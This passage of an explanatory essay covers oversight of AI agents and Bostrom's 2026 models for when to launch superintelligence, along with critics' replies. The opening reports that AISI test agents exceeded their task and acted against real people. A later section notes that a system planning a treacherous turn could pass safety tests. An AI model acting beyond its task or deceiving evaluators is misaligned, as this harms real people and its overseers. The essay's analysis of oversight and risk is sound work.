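AISI also learned that its own tests need oversight. During one of its cybersecurity tests, agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI disclosed this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI has since restricted the agents' internet access and begun to monitor such tests in real time, which can stop an agent before it does harm.

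A regulator would also need access to a model's actions and reasoning, which the company holds. It might have to rent its AI overseer from one of the few companies that make capable models, perhaps the same one it was investigating. The regulator's overseer and the company's own would then probably tend to make the same mistakes. The legal scholar Christoph Winter argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that companies should not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it (*Suspicious Minds*, 2026). A law could require companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, but companies would first need to know how to do that.

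Regulators would also find it hard to learn how often an overseer misses harmful actions. In the example of a million actions, about 990,000 pass without an alarm, and five of those are harmful. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding one. A better method, which AISI used, is to give the overseer examples that people already know to be harmful. If it catches 95 out of 100, the inspector has a rough idea of its miss rate, at least for the kinds of harm that people have thought of.

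## Does the danger mean that superintelligence should not be built?

Bostrom did not conclude in 2003 that superintelligence should not be built, and he does not think so now. Not building it is the obvious precaution if people can't be sure of controlling it, either directly or through AI overseers. But in the models in a paper he published in early 2026, building it fairly soon is often the best choice, even at a risk of death that most people would find appalling.

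### If every future life counts

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom compared the loss from developing advanced technology late with the loss from never developing it. Each year of delay means fewer people ever live, and the number lost could be huge if humanity would otherwise have settled other galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of all the lives that could be lived. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of that time.

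This is an argument for patience, but not for a permanent ban. If humanity never built a superintelligence, it might lose most of its potential, which could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own definition. In the 2003 paper that defined superintelligence, Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons, so the total risk would probably be lowest if people built one as soon as possible, though with great care.

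### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people who already exist, leaving out future generations. About 170,000 of these people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people will still die if they refuse to build it.

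In his simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, they have 1,400, unless the launch kills everyone, which has probability *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 0.97$$

The figure of 1,400 years is how much longer people would live on average if medicine could keep everyone at the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. If medicine raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest risk at which launching superintelligence increased life expectancy would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. The limit therefore depends heavily on a guess about future medicine.

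A launch could also raise people's average remaining life while very probably killing everyone. With a 96 per cent risk that everyone died at once, the average would be 56 years, compared with 40 without a launch. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, and some of his later models allow for this. In a reply to a reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he denied that the simple model shows a 97 per cent risk to be acceptable, although his table of these limits has the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

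### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, to 45 per cent and then 40.5. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year during the wait, and some of them would have lived for centuries after a successful launch.

In the first year, waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Half of the 2.5 per cent who die would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting costs about 1.25 points and is clearly worth it. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it. The gain and the loss balance when the risk *P* reaches

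$$P = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1400), and *k* is the speed of safety progress, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. *P* comes to about 19 per cent. In this model, the best time to launch is therefore after 9.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to that level.

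Slow safety research can make waiting less attractive. If research cut the risk by only 1 per cent a year, waiting a year would lower a 50 per cent risk by half a point, but the delay would bring a loss of 1.25 points. Under the model, it would then be better to launch at once, despite a 50 per cent chance of disaster. This reasoning makes sense for a dying patient whose surgeon's skills are not improving, but it is disturbing when applied to a whole species.

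Bostrom then changes what the model counts. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delays are:

| What counts | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| The same, but each later year counts 3% less | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
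| Also, extra years matter less to people who have many | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting later years makes people more willing to delay superintelligence, because most of its benefits are centuries away. The prospect of a better life after launch has the opposite effect, since each year of delay is another year of the worse life they have now.

The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. By the formula above, someone with five years left should want an immediate launch at a 50 per cent risk, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including people who are old or ill, would favour an earlier launch.

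### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to move quickly until they can build a superintelligence and then be ready to pause before they deploy it fully. He expects researchers to learn much more from the actual system than from weaker ones.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first four months or so after the capability arrives, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year for five years after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which would lower the risk to about 26 per cent. In several other scenarios, it is best to speed up development before the capability arrives, so that people sooner reach the period when safety work is most productive.

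The advice depends on how much researchers can learn during the pause. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, he assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail them. But a system planning a treacherous turn would pass them, so developers might end the pause more confident without being any safer.

Also, a company can pause on its own only until its rivals catch up. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so even a pause of 1.3 years would probably require an agreement. He suggests that the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

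Bostrom is more wary of a long ban. Work might move to secret or military projects, or computers might keep improving during the ban, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the ban, or never lift it. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. However, *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), an interview with him on the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, is billed in its description as explaining why he thinks people should keep building, "even at the risk of annihilation".

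### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

The paper shocked some of Bostrom's admirers. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström names Bostrom as one of the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI. Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, the view that people should speed up AI development, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Häggström notes that Bostrom has not withdrawn his earlier warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Bostrom says the case for an early launch holds even on very pessimistic assumptions about the danger. The main change from *Astronomical Waste* is that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the lives of existing people. Bostrom told readers of the later paper that he would not defend this as the correct view, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He called it one possible part of a more complex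 view.

Häggström thinks this is too convenient. He accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom could let people use the paper to support a fast launch while telling critics that he was only calculating what follows from one moral view. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first and postponing the calculation that includes future generations.

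The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the limits of his analysis in the title and introduction, but he also writes without qualification that superintelligence is like risky surgery. When the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper out of context, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström exaggerates a little in the other direction when he says that launching at once is sometimes the best choice in the models, even with a 95 per cent risk. That result holds only if safety research makes no progress, and with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year the best choice is never to launch.

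Häggström's point about consent is stronger. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. Bostrom has replied to a similar point from Kulveit that analysing the trade-offs is useful whoever makes the final decision. That is true, but a heart patient chooses for himself and risks only his own life, while a company that launched a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, most of whom had never agreed to it.

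### Do only the living count?

Kulveit also objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives, because they also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people who care about their grandchildren may want a later launch, while those who care about their elderly parents may want an earlier one. This answers only part of the objection, since people may also care about great-grandchildren who don't exist yet.

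Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that an earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's whole future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might be born in future millennia. Habryka accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

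Another reader drew a more uncomfortable implication from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet that would leave 240 million people to have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people also object to such unequal outcomes. Neither reply changes the fact that only the gamble risks ending humanity.

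Even a little concern for future people can greatly lengthen the best delay before launching superintelligence. One reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 to 6 per cent.

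### Which disagreements are about facts?

If only humanity's survival counts, people should wait much longer. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against other threats that it could remove, such as biological and nuclear weapons. Suppose these other threats have a probability *h* of destroying humanity each year until the launch, and a successful launch ends them. The chance of survival is then highest if people launch when the risk from AI has fallen to

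$$P = \frac{h}{h+k}$$

If *h* is 0.1 per cent and research again cuts the AI risk by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until that risk is below 1 per cent. The best delays compare with those in Bostrom's basic model as follows:

| Risk at the start | Only the lives of existing people count | Only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 16 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
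| 99% | 15.9 years | 44 years |

Two people who agree that the risk is 50 per cent can therefore differ by nearly 30 years on how long to wait, because they disagree about whose lives count. No experiment on AI could settle that question. Waiting also has a real downside, since at the death rate Bostrom uses, about six in ten people now alive would die during a 38-year wait.

Two people who both count only existing lives can differ by 16 years on how long to delay superintelligence because one puts the risk from AI at 5 per cent and the other at 99. Better evidence about AI could narrow that gap. Evidence about other dangers matters too, because if they had a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, the 38-year delay would shrink to about 17.

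Some objections to Bostrom's paper are also about facts. Several readers complained that he neglects ways to extend life without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful because fewer people would die of old age in the meantime. Bostrom does examine this possibility. In the scenario where the best pause is 1.3 years, it lengthens to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, and to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. But as one reader pointed out, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

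Others suggested cryonics, freezing people who have died in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom thinks the methods have a decent chance of working already, but hardly anyone uses them. He agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to launch later.

The model also assumes that everyone benefits if the launch succeeds. If only 3,000 billionaires got to live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. Another reader feared that the owners of an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which some people would think worse than death. This could happen without any failure of alignment, since the machine would be doing what its owners wanted.

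### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom, the ban would cover advanced AI, the computers needed to build it and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain, partly because engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part. Soares discusses this in his interview in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

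Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their forecast supports a similar conclusion even for someone who doesn't value future generations. If the risk is 99 per cent and research cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is 35.5 years. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, it is 97 years. If research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom and the supporters of a ban may therefore disagree less about ethics than his paper suggests, and more about how fast researchers can make AI safe.

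The political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a treaty in June 2026. A conditional ban, like the one in the 2025 statement that Hinton and Bengio signed, partly addresses Bostrom's worry that a moratorium might never end, though governments could still dispute whether anyone had met the conditions. One of Bostrom's readers doubted that enforcement would require tyranny. Governments already control nuclear material without a totalitarian world state, and for now large data centres are not obviously harder to control.

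Paul Christiano wants a more limited pause. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, he gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China might steal a superintelligence, and it would then be too dangerous for the company that built it to slow down, even if its models were going wrong. He also thinks that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

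LeCun has compared banning superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody could have written sensible safety rules for jets then, because the first jet aircraft did not fly until 1939. The comparison works if superintelligence is similarly distant, but much less well if Christiano's forecast is even roughly right, because people would then have to set the rules before they had much experience with superintelligence.

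It also assumes that people can learn from failures. In early 1954, two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight. Investigators tested another Comet in a water tank and found that repeated changes in cabin pressure had weakened the metal. Later designs avoided the fault. Supporters of a ban fear an accident that would leave no one alive to investigate it. LeCun thinks engineers would notice and correct a dangerous machine long before that point, so his dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is mainly about how AI will behave, not whether future generations matter.
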